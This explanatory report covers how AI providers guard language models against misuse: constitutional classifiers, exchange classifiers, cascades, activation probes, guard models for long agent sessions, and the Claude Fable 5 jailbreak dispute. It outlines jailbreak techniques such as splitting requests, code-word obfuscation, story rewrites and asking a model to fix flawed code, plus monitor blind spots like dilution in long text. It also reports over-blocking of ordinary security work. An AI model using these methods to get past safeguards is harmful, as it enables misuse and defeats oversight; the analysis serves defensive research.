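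In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack the practical version for a week. Four participants got detailed answers to all eight questions, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak. Successful attackers used codes and role-play, and replaced the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless words. Unlike real attackers, they had an automatic grader that showed them when they had succeeded. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, while in normal use it could have patched them or investigated users who kept triggering them.

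### Why separate checks failed

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe two weaknesses that further testing exposed.

In a reconstruction attack, the user splits a harmful request into individually harmless pieces, scatters them through something ordinary, such as a large program, and asks the model to put them together. The main model reassembles the request as part of answering, but the input classifier would have to reassemble it separately to detect it.

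In an obfuscation attack, the user gets the model to disguise its reply, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings". The result looks like cooking advice to an output classifier that reads only the reply, because the meaning depends on the prompt. The input classifier receives the prompt and was trained on attempts to set up a code, but it runs before there is a reply to check.

Such tricks usually make the model less capable, because it has to handle the disguise while solving the problem. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. They were not very reassured by these drops, because the difference between the two attacks suggested that attackers could find disguises that weaken the model even less.

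### The exchange classifier

The redesign replaced the separate classifiers with one exchange classifier, which evaluates a reply together with its prompt. It still checks the prompt first, so it can stop an obviously harmful request before the model answers. Then it rechecks the exchange every few tokens as the reply grows. In the food-flavoring case, the classifier has both the instruction to use code words and the text that uses them. In a reconstruction attack, the main model often reassembles the request in its reply, and the result tends to resemble the coded messages the classifier has learned to block.

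Cunningham and colleagues built a classifier that reads the whole exchange without needing a new training method. They gave their existing input classifier, which they had trained from the small model Claude 3.5 Haiku, the reply as well as the prompt. This took about 50% more compute than the old pair of input and output classifiers, because the old output classifier had been a smaller model.

Paid testers attacked both designs to compare them. An attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to at least six of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. Testers found 13 in 695,000 queries against the old design (0.019 per thousand) and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier (0.009 per thousand).

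The rate fell by half, but the new rate rests on only two discoveries. If both designs had the same true rate, and the 15 discoveries were independent, a split at least this favorable to the exchange classifier would occur about a quarter of the time. The designs also guarded different Claude models, though Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this made much difference. The time attackers needed also suggests that the exchange classifier was harder to break. Four attacks on the old design got answers to all eight questions, and they took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours.

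### The cascade

The next change was a cascade, in which a small classifier screens every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones to the larger main classifier. A flag from the first classifier doesn't block anything, so Cunningham and colleagues could accept many false alarms and set its threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of known attacks. About 10% of traffic went on to the main classifier.

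If $c$ is the cost of running the main classifier on one exchange and the screening classifier costs a third as much, the average cost per exchange is

$$\frac{c}{3} + 0.10\,c \approx 0.43\,c.$$

The whole system used 5.4 times less computation than the exchange classifier alone. Much of this saving came from the newer main classifier rather than the cascade. That classifier, trained from Claude Haiku 4.5, would have cut computation by a factor of three even if it had checked everything.

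Testers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, the same rate as for the exchange classifier. No attack from the paid program got the model to answer all eight questions in enough detail. However, Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks using considerable effort and automated tools. The conference abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes this intermediate system but mentions only the program's result, so the abstract alone gives too favorable an impression.

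Cunningham and colleagues compare the cascade with OpenAI's safeguards for biology, where a fast classifier checks whether a conversation is about biology and a slower one examines the ones that are. Anthropic's screening classifier instead looks for jailbreak attempts.

### Activation probes

The screening classifier accounts for about 77% of the cascade's compute because it runs on every exchange. To save much more, Anthropic needed a way to screen that used less compute.

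When a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The model calculates these anyway, so a classifier that uses them adds very little computation. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that such a classifier could perform about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the main model.

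The simplest kind is a linear probe. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for token $t$:

$$z_t = w \cdot a_t + b.$$

Here $a_t$ contains the activations, and $w$ and $b$ come from training. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the score into a probability, so a score of 0 means 50%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

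A score for every token creates a problem, because one odd token could stop a harmless reply. The probe therefore learns from the average over the last 16 tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}.$$

Suppose 15 tokens score −3 and one scores 6. The token scoring 6 would give a probability of harm above 99% on its own, but the average of all 16 scores is about −2.4, which gives 8%. If all 16 tokens score 2, the average is 2 and the probability is 88%. The probe therefore reacts to a run of suspicious tokens and mostly ignores a single high score. In practice, Anthropic instead uses a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because the system then has to store only one number.

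Training is also difficult because each example has one label for the whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may start with several harmless paragraphs. Ordinary training would penalize the probe for giving those paragraphs a low score. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the error at each position in proportion to $e^{\bar z_t}$. If the smoothed score is −3 in the harmless opening and 3 in the harmful part, a position in the harmful part counts about 400 times as much as one in the opening. This weighting also penalizes false alarms heavily, because a high score in a harmless exchange gets a large weight.

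They tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming, with all classifiers set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The probe did better than the small screening classifier and almost as well as the main one. Smoothing and weighting helped, as did using the activations from every layer, which gave an attack success rate of about 1.4%. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

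Combining the probe with the main classifier worked better than combining two text classifiers, because the probe tended to make different mistakes from the main classifier. Cunningham and colleagues chose the mix on their test data, so the result is slightly optimistic, but an equal mix did nearly as well.

Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* also argues that attackers will find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal activations than its output. This is plausible for a closed model, since outsiders can't observe the activations, but it isn't true of all detectors that use activations. Derya and Sunar beat one such detector, JBShield, about half the time on an open model.

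### The final system

In the final design, the probe monitors every exchange while the model writes. If its score passes a threshold, the main classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

For example, a probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −3 give −0.25, so a strongly negative score from the main classifier can outweigh a fairly high probe score. A classifier score of −2 would not have brought the total below zero.

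Anthropic ran this system on a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, from December 2025 to January 2026, without letting it block anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the main classifier. Since the probe uses almost no computation, the system's average computation is about $0.055\,c$, roughly an eighth of the cascade's $0.43\,c$. The system used about 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier alone. Anthropic estimates that using it to guard Claude Opus 4, a larger model, would add about 1% in computation.

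| System | Cost relative to old design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and main classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic compares the final 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025 and reports a drop of 87%. But the old design refused only 0.073% of traffic when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it for this comparison. Most of the drop therefore came from something other than the new architecture, such as better training data, different thresholds or a different way of measuring. The final system refuses slightly more than the two intermediate ones. The 0.05% also includes any requests that were harmful, so the false-alarm rate is probably a little lower.

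Anthropic kept most of the original prompt classifier. The main classifier is still a small language model trained on synthetic examples from a constitution, and the system still compares its score with a threshold. Anthropic dropped the output classifier that read replies without their prompts, stopped running a full language model on every exchange, and ended the rule that a single classifier's flag was enough to block a user.

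This solves one problem with the single-turn test, because checking every exchange no longer has to take much compute. The system also doesn't depend on harmful intent being visible in the user's message. But it still judges text, and Anthropic tested it with fixed questions that a chatbot could answer in writing.

### How much the red-teaming shows

The final system went through more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. With one discovery in 198,000 queries, the true rate could be as high as about 0.028 per thousand (at 95% confidence), which is above the 0.019 found for the old design. So this result alone doesn't prove that the final system is more robust.

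Combining the three newer systems, which all judge the whole exchange, gives stronger evidence. They had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old design. A difference that large in their favor would arise by chance only about 4% of the time. The comparison is still rough, because Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards between tests.

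The test also used only eight questions, all about weapons capable of mass harm. An attack that worked on five would not have counted as high-risk. The results are weak evidence about fraud or hacking, where harmful and legitimate requests can look much more alike and the rules in the constitution would have to separate them differently.

The absence of a universal jailbreak in January was no longer good evidence of security by May, when *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested an automated attack on the three Claude models that Anthropic had protected with these classifiers, including Sonnet 4.5. On 25 harmful biology prompts, 92–100% of the attempts got past the exchange classifier then in use, and the models lost less than 5% of their capability. Cunningham and colleagues had worried that a jailbreak could do both. The attack requires a well-resourced adversary,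 so the classifiers may still stop most people, but they can't be the only safeguard against a determined group.

### Later versions

Anthropic's safeguards plan for its more dangerous models supplements blocking with stronger classifiers that check for jailbreaks afterward, when speed matters less. The plan also gives some approved users access without the blocks.

The two-stage design has also been applied to other harms and developed at other companies. NeuralTrust, a security company, reports that Claude Opus 5 uses a probe followed by a language-model classifier to screen for hacking. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind independently published a very similar design in the same month as Anthropic.

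The response to a flag has changed too. When a request to Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, is flagged on certain topics, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happens in under 5% of sessions and that some of those requests are harmless. This figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05% from January, because a session can contain many requests and the new safeguards cover more subjects. But it shows that a very low flag rate in one field doesn't guarantee a low one when a provider extends the method to others.

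By August, Anthropic had cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms but still barred riskier work such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). A week after that report, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had left its bioweapon classifiers off for 11 months in exchanges with contractors. The classifiers themselves did not fail, since those exchanges never passed through them.

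The newest addition has the main model check its own conversations for misuse. After each reply, Anthropic's system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation, and Claude returns the type of harm, a priority for human review and a one-sentence explanation. Like the probes, this saves computation by reusing the model's existing processing of the conversation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. That rate would be far too high for blocking users, but it is more tolerable for choosing which conversations to examine further.

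These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't count misuse that both missed. Self-assessment has nevertheless found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. A jailbreak that misleads the model while it answers could also mislead its assessment, because the jailbreak is still in the conversation, so there is good reason to keep a separate classifier as well.

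## Guard models on long sessions: context length, delay and cost

An agent's session can be hundreds of times longer than a chat exchange, so developers have to decide how much of the session the guard model reads at each check and when to run the checks.

### The cost of rereading

Suppose an agent takes 200 steps, and each step adds 2,000 tokens of reasoning, tool calls and results. By the end, the session is 400,000 tokens long. A guard model that rereads everything at every step processes

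$$2{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 200) = 2{,}000 \times \frac{200 \times 201}{2} = 40.2 \text{ million tokens},$$

or about 100 times the length of the session. Doubling the number of steps would roughly quadruple the total.

Caching removes most of the computation needed to reread the session. A language model's computation for a token usually depends only on that token and the ones before it. If the guard's prompt at step 101 begins with the exact text of its prompt at step 100, the guard can reuse its stored results and process only the 2,000 new tokens. It still has to relate each new token to all the earlier ones, and the stored results take up memory until the session ends.

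Caching stops working when the beginning of the prompt changes. A guard that reads only the last 8,000 tokens drops its oldest step whenever a new one is added, so it has to process nearly the whole window again. With caching, a guard that reads the full history can process fewer tokens than one with a short window.

| What the guard reads at each step | Tokens processed | With caching | What it tends to miss |
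|---|---|---|---|
| Everything so far | 40.2 million | 0.4 million | Short harmful passages in a lot of harmless text |
| The last 8,000 tokens | 1.6 million | About 1.6 million | Harm that depends on anything more than four steps back |
| Only the new text | 0.4 million | 0.4 million | Harm that takes more than one step |

For example, an agent might read a file of passwords at step 20 and email its contents to a stranger at step 150. A guard that reads only new text checks the two steps separately, and each may look ordinary. An 8,000-token window is far too short to cover both, and the user's request drops out of it after the fourth step unless the developer copies the request into every check. A guard that reads the whole session has all the evidence if the session fits into its context window, but it may still overlook that evidence. None of these guards can detect misuse that a user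 spreads over separate sessions.

### False alarms over 200 checks

If each check has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance that a harmless session triggers at least one is

$$1 - 0.999^{200} \approx 18\%.$$

To get this down to 1%, the developer would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.005% per check.

The checks are not independent if the guard rereads the same text. A harmless line that triggers a false alarm at step 30 is still in the text at step 31 and will probably trigger another. Fewer than 18% of sessions would then have a false alarm, but those sessions could have one at every step.

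How much this matters depends on what happens after an alarm. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that approves or blocks tool calls by Claude Code, the company's programming agent, so that users don't have to. Anthropic tuned it mainly to stop the agent from doing more than the user asked for, rather than to prevent misuse by users, but the arithmetic is the same. When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it stops and asks the user how to proceed.

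The classifier has two stages. A fast filter answers only yes or no and wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless calls. If the filter alone decided what to block, about a quarter of harmless sessions with 200 independent checks would reach the limit of 20 blocks. The calls it flags therefore go to a second stage, which reasons before deciding and reduces the false-alarm rate to 0.4%. Both stages use the same prompt except for the final instruction, so nearly all of the second stage's prompt is already in the cache.

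Even at 0.4%, about 55% of such sessions would have at least one false alarm. That would be intolerable if each false alarm ended the session, but here it usually leads to a single retry. The lower false-alarm rate also came with more missed harmful actions. The full system missed 17% of them in a set of 52 real cases, compared with 6.6% for the fast filter alone.

Actual sessions have fewer checks than steps, because reading files and editing code inside the project don't go through the classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included a block. Some of those blocks were presumably justified.

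### Before, during or after the action

A guard that checks each tool call before the agent runs it adds its full delay to every step, but it can stop an email before the agent sends it. A check that runs while the model is writing adds little delay, but the user may read part of a harmful reply before the check stops it. Such a check can stop a tool call only if the software waits for the check's result before running the call.

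Reviewing a session after it ends adds no delay, and the reviewer can use a slower model and read the whole trajectory. The provider can still ban the user, restore a deleted file from a backup or change a leaked password, but it can't take back a sent email or recover data that someone has copied.

OpenAI's software for building agents runs checks on the user's input in parallel with the agent by default. OpenAI warns that the agent may already have used tools by the time a check fails. Developers can make the agent wait for the checks instead, which OpenAI recommends when starting it early would be too risky or expensive. They can also pause a run until a person approves a sensitive action.

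Human approval is slow, and people get worse at it as a session goes on. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, a clearly dangerous command appeared partway through a programming session. People blocked it about 17% of the time early in the session, but only about 5% of the time after 50 or more approval requests. The automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate did not change with session length. This is a good reason to ask users only about the few actions where their judgment is most useful.

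Checking each tool call before it runs can block many attacks without making an agent much less useful. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small guard model to judge both proposed tool calls and finished trajectories. On two agent benchmarks, checking calls before execution reduced the average attack success rate by 77% compared with no guard and lowered the agent's score on ordinary tasks by 2.8 points. Each check took about 0.6 seconds, and the checks made up 7% of the time per task.

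The delay depends largely on how much the guard has to write. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports a median delay of 19 to 25 milliseconds, not counting the network, for a guard that outputs a single token. At that speed, 200 checks would add about five seconds. But the guard reads at most 4,096 tokens, which is only two steps of the example session.

Guards that reason before deciding take longer. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, trained a guard that writes down its reasoning and then chooses whether to run an action, refuse it or ask the user. It added 1.57 seconds per step, compared with 0.15 seconds for Llama Guard 3. The agent took 3.75 seconds per step. Over 200 steps, the added delay would total about five minutes for the reasoning guard and 30 seconds for Llama Guard 3.

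*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) found an even wider range of delays in tests with simulated robots. Fixed rules added practically no delay. Guards that call one specially trained model per check added 0.12 to 0.60 seconds per task, and a guard that reasons about every small movement added almost 23 seconds.

A developer can keep the slow guard and call it less often. In *Agent-Sentry* (2026), fast checks without a language model settle all but 3.1% of actions, and a model judges the rest, taking 1.2 seconds for each. The average delay per run was 0.073 seconds, compared with 2.4 seconds if the model judged every action. Those runs averaged only two actions to check, but at the same rate a session with 200 would need about six judgments. These would take about seven seconds, compared with four minutes if the model judged all 200.

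### How guard models do on long text

A guard with enough time to read the whole session may still miss harmful content in it. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 13 guard models on short harmful passages placed in harmless text from Wikipedia. On average, the models caught 76% of the harmful passages when the full text was 256 words long and 25% when it was 32,768 words long. (These averages use the strict setting for the two models that have one.) The longest texts are about as long as 22 steps of the example session.

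| Guard model | 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% |
| PolyGuard | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% |
| WildGuard | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% |

The average false-alarm rate barely changed, so most guards flagged less as the text grew. WildGuard also produced unusable output for 40% of the longest texts.

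The main cause was dilution, meaning that the harmful passage made up a smaller share of the text. When Chen and colleagues filled the whole text with copies of the harmful passage, detection fell much less, from 85% to 68%. Guards also did worse when the passage was in the middle of the text. The average for six guards also fell when the surrounding text wasn't from Wikipedia, from 84% to 49% with program code and from 69% to 27% with real chatbot conversations.

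One remedy is to check the text in pieces and raise an alarm if the guard flags any of them. This restored most of the lost accuracy but increased false alarms. With pieces of 512 words, the false-alarm rate rose from 14% for one piece to 35% for 64 pieces. With pieces of 64 words, it reached 75% on the longest texts.

These rates are hard to apply to real sessions. Many of the harmless passages came from safety benchmarks and look suspicious, so the starting rate is higher than it would be for ordinary text. But Chen and colleagues removed any Wikipedia passage that one of a set of guard models flagged, which nobody can do for an agent's tool results, so the rate might rise faster in real use. Checking pieces separately also misses harm that is apparent only when the guard reads them together.

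Another remedy is to shorten the session before judging it. *TRACE* (2026), which is unrelated to the attack of the same name, compresses the whole trajectory before selecting evidence from it. In a controlled test, its safety score fell only from about 79% to 76% as the context grew to more than 8,000 words. The score for a method that selected what to keep as the session progressed fell from about 78% to 55%.

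Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out tool results mainly because they may contain prompt injections, and the agent's own text because it could contain persuasive excuses. Including both made the classifier less accurate, perhaps because the longer text was harder to read. But without them, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the job's name in a search or made it up.

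### Probes for Gemini

An activation probe can process only the activations for new tokens and still draw on the rest of the session, because those activations already depend on the earlier tokens in the main model's context. But the probe has to combine its scores for all the tokens into one, which can dilute the signal from a harmful passage, just as averaging perplexity does.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied this problem by training probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The attack prompts used for training had fewer than 10,000 tokens. The long test prompts consisted mostly of public code, with a harmful or harmless request added. Those with harmless requests averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

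The simplest probe averages the scores. If $z_j$ is the score of token $j$ in a prompt of $n$ tokens, the result is

$$f_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} z_j.$$

Suppose ordinary tokens score −1, harmful ones score 8, and the probe flags a prompt if the average score is above 4. A 30-token prompt with 20 harmful tokens averages 5, so the probe flags it. If the same 20 tokens are in a 300-token prompt, the average is −0.4. In a 900,000-token prompt, it is almost exactly −1, the average for a harmless prompt.

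An attention probe gives more weight to tokens that seem relevant:

$$f_{\text{attn}} = \frac{\sum_j e^{a_j} z_j}{\sum_j e^{a_j}},$$

where the probe learns to compute the relevance $a_j$ from the activations. (The full version adds up several such averages, called heads.) If $a_j$ is 6 for harmful tokens and 0 for ordinary ones, each harmful token counts about 400 times as much. In the 30-token prompt, the harmful tokens have 99.9% of the total weight. In the 900,000-token prompt, they have only 0.9%, because there are so many ordinary tokens, and the result is about −0.9.

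A probe can avoid dilution by using the highest score instead of an average:

$$f_{\max} = \max_j z_j.$$

In the example, this gives 8 at any length. Kramár and colleagues call their version MultiMax because it takes the maximum for each of several heads and adds these maximums.

When the maximum token score is used, every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. Suppose the scores of ordinary tokens are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. The chance that any given token exceeds a threshold of 4 is about 1 in 3.5 million. The chance of a false alarm is then 0.03% for a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens and 23% for one of 900,000 tokens.

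The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected is a compromise. It computes an attention-weighted average over every run of ten tokens and takes the highest result:

$$f_{\text{roll}} = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{a_j} z_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{a_j}}.$$

In the example, a window inside the harmful passage still scores 8. As with Anthropic's 16-token average, a single odd token matters much less. With equal weights, the average of ten ordinary tokens would have a standard deviation of only 0.32 and would practically never reach 4. Real averages vary more than this because neighboring tokens tend to have similar scores. The window can also miss a very short harmful passage. Five harmful tokens and five ordinary ones would average 3.5 with equal weights, just below the threshold. The attention weights reduce this problem.

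The results on long prompts follow the same pattern:

| How the probe combines scores | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted average | 87.9% | 0% |
| MultiMax | 0% | 44.0% |
| Highest value of a running average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention-weighted average, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |

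The MultiMax row is for a probe trained with attention weighting and switched to maxima afterward. Anthropic's method, the running average, gives each token half the weight of the next one.

The last row shows that an ordinary attention probe can handle long prompts if it has trained on them. But the activations from long prompts don't fit into the memory of the machines that train the probe, and moving them in and out made training 22 times as expensive. The ten-token window got similar results without any long prompts in its training data.

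### Other kinds of change

Long prompts were only one of the ways in which the test data differed from the training data. The selected probe did well on some of the others but not all:

| Test data | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier |
|---|---|---|
| *Attacks missed* | | |
| Short prompts | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that gradually become harmful | 26.3% | 13.5% |
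| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| *False alarms* | | |
| Short coding prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Long coding prompts | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations | 11.5% | 19.7% |

The probe missed about twice as many attacks as Gemini did when the attacks developed over a conversation or took the form of a story. Its training data included only 41 harmful conversations, so more examples might help. The results for harmless security conversations are uncertain because, judging by the percentages, the test set probably had only 61 of them.

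Kramár and colleagues combine these results into a weighted error that mostly penalizes false alarms on ordinary prompts. The selected probe has an error of 2.64% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.04%. These figures don't match the weights given in the paper, which count a missed attack more heavily and would give errors of about 4.2% and 3.1%. Either way, Gemini is somewhat more accurate, but the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

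In a cascade, the probe decides alone when its score is very low or very high, and Gemini handles the uncertain cases. The cascade had a lower weighted error than Gemini alone, though the confidence intervals overlap, and cost about one fiftieth as much. For the most accurate setting, the paper gives the share of prompts sent to Gemini as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. If all prompts cost the same, either share would put the cost above one fiftieth of Gemini's, so the one-fiftieth figure may come from a different setting.

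Kramár and colleagues state that their new probe techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks. The story attacks in the table were fairly simple, since Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote each one in a single attempt. In a separate test, giving the attacking model feedback over several rounds worked no better than letting it make the same number of fresh attempts.

Google has used the findings to put probes into public versions of Gemini. But the experiments covered only the model's input and did not test whether a probe could flag an agent partway through a run. Scores for an agent's reasoning and tool calls might differ from scores for a user's prompt, so a developer would have to set a new threshold and measure false alarms over whole sessions.

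## Claude Fable 5 and harmful uses of ordinary coding requests

A guard model may be unable to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones even when it processes the whole session, because attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing. In June 2026, a dispute over one such request led Anthropic to withdraw its newest models for more than two weeks.

### Release, suspension and return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organizations that defend important software, through a program called Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was for the general public, so it came with classifiers that flagged requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy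 the model's abilities. Flagged requests went to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic reported that in launch tests of Fable 5, participants in a bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses, spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief test. In a single-turn test, another outside partner sent the model harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none of them.

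Within three days, the US government had heard of a way around the safeguards. According to Tech Policy Press, an Amazon researcher's finding reached officials through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. On June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it would need a license to let any foreign national use either model, even inside the United States. The department relied on a 2018 law about emerging technologies. An export-control expert told the Miami Herald that the department had never used this power. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

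On June 26, the government allowed some US organizations to use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier trained to block the reported technique.

### A request to fix code

Anthropic had privately shown the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has helped write international standards for disclosing software flaws. She explains in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review this code for security issues but complied when they asked it to fix it.

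Moussouris and Anthropic describe the results differently. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the model identified several vulnerabilities and produced code showing how to exploit one of them. Moussouris writes that the researchers took several manual steps to turn the model's output into scripts for testing the repairs. The same program could fit both descriptions, since whether it is a test or an attack depends on whose system it is run against.

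A programmer or a model has to find a flaw before fixing it. Someone who wants to exploit the flaw also has to find it, and can give the model the same file and the same instruction. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, a note on Moussouris's post, the developer Simon Willison (2026) is baffled that anyone would object to a model fixing flaws. He points out that coding models are supposed to fix bugs, and that security flaws are the most important bugs to fix.

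A classifier can learn to recognize detailed instructions for making a chemical weapon because they are dangerous whoever receives them, but most people who receive a corrected file will use it harmlessly. If one in 200 people who send a particular request to fix a file is planning an attack, and all 200 send the same text, a classifier that reads only the text has to block all of them or none. Reading the reply too, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does, will not help if the replies are also the same. The chat-era assumption that harmful intent is visible in the user's message fails here even though the attacker uses no code words or disguise.

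### The safety margin

A provider can still decide which mistakes it prefers. Let $p$ be the probability that a request is harmful, $L$ the cost of answering a harmful request and $B$ the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking has the lower expected cost when

$$pL > (1-p)B, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{B}{B+L}.$$

If helping an attacker is 999 times as bad as blocking a harmless user, the provider should block any request with more than a 0.1% chance of being harmful. The request in the example has a 0.5% chance, so the provider should block it, even though 199 of the 200 people who sent it meant no harm.

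Anthropic's classifiers have a "safety margin", which means they block some requests that are probably harmless so that harmful ones are less likely to get through. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that this would frustrate users.

*Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic* (Сизов, 2026), the Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, describes complaints from the first days after Claude Fable 5's release. Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, found that the model would reject even a request to read a blog post if the post had some connection to security. Matt Suiche, also a security specialist, found that asking for secure code was enough to trigger a switch to a weaker model. He suspected that the safeguards were reacting to keywords.

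Because a blocked user still gets an answer from Opus 4.8, the switch reduces $B$ and makes a wide margin easier to justify. But it also limits what blocking can achieve. When Anthropic repeated the Amazon researchers' work, Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration as Fable 5. An attacker switched to Opus 4.8 may get equivalent help with simple flaws, unless that model's own safeguards prevent it. The switch mainly keeps attackers from getting help that only the stronger Fable 5 can give.

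In a follow-up post in early July, Anthropic divided security requests into four groups. Two of them are "dual use", meaning useful for both attack and defense.

| Group | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorized test attacks, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't easily find | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
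| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as part of the margin |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, fixing simple or known flaws | Allow, apart from false alarms |

The division between high-risk and low-risk searches is sensible in principle but hard for a classifier to apply. A user who asks the model to fix a file may not know what is wrong with it, and until the model has found the flaw, nobody knows whether a weaker model could have found it. A classifier that reads the reply can examine the flaw but would still have to estimate how hard it was to find.

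### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic uses the margin to sort jailbreaks by how much they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets an answer to a request inside the margin, one that the classifiers should have blocked but that is very unlikely to be harmful. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behavior, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic considers all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June to be minor.

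The wide margin may have contributed to the dispute. If Fable 5 had agreed to review the code, getting it to fix the code would not have counted as bypassing anything. When a provider blocks a larger number of harmless requests, there are more ways to get a harmless answer that the safeguards were supposed to prevent. Each such answer looks like a safeguard failure to someone who assumes that everything blocked is dangerous.

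The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but results against fixed attacks have been a poor guide to how defenses cope with people who adapt. Anthropic admits that the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how many more.

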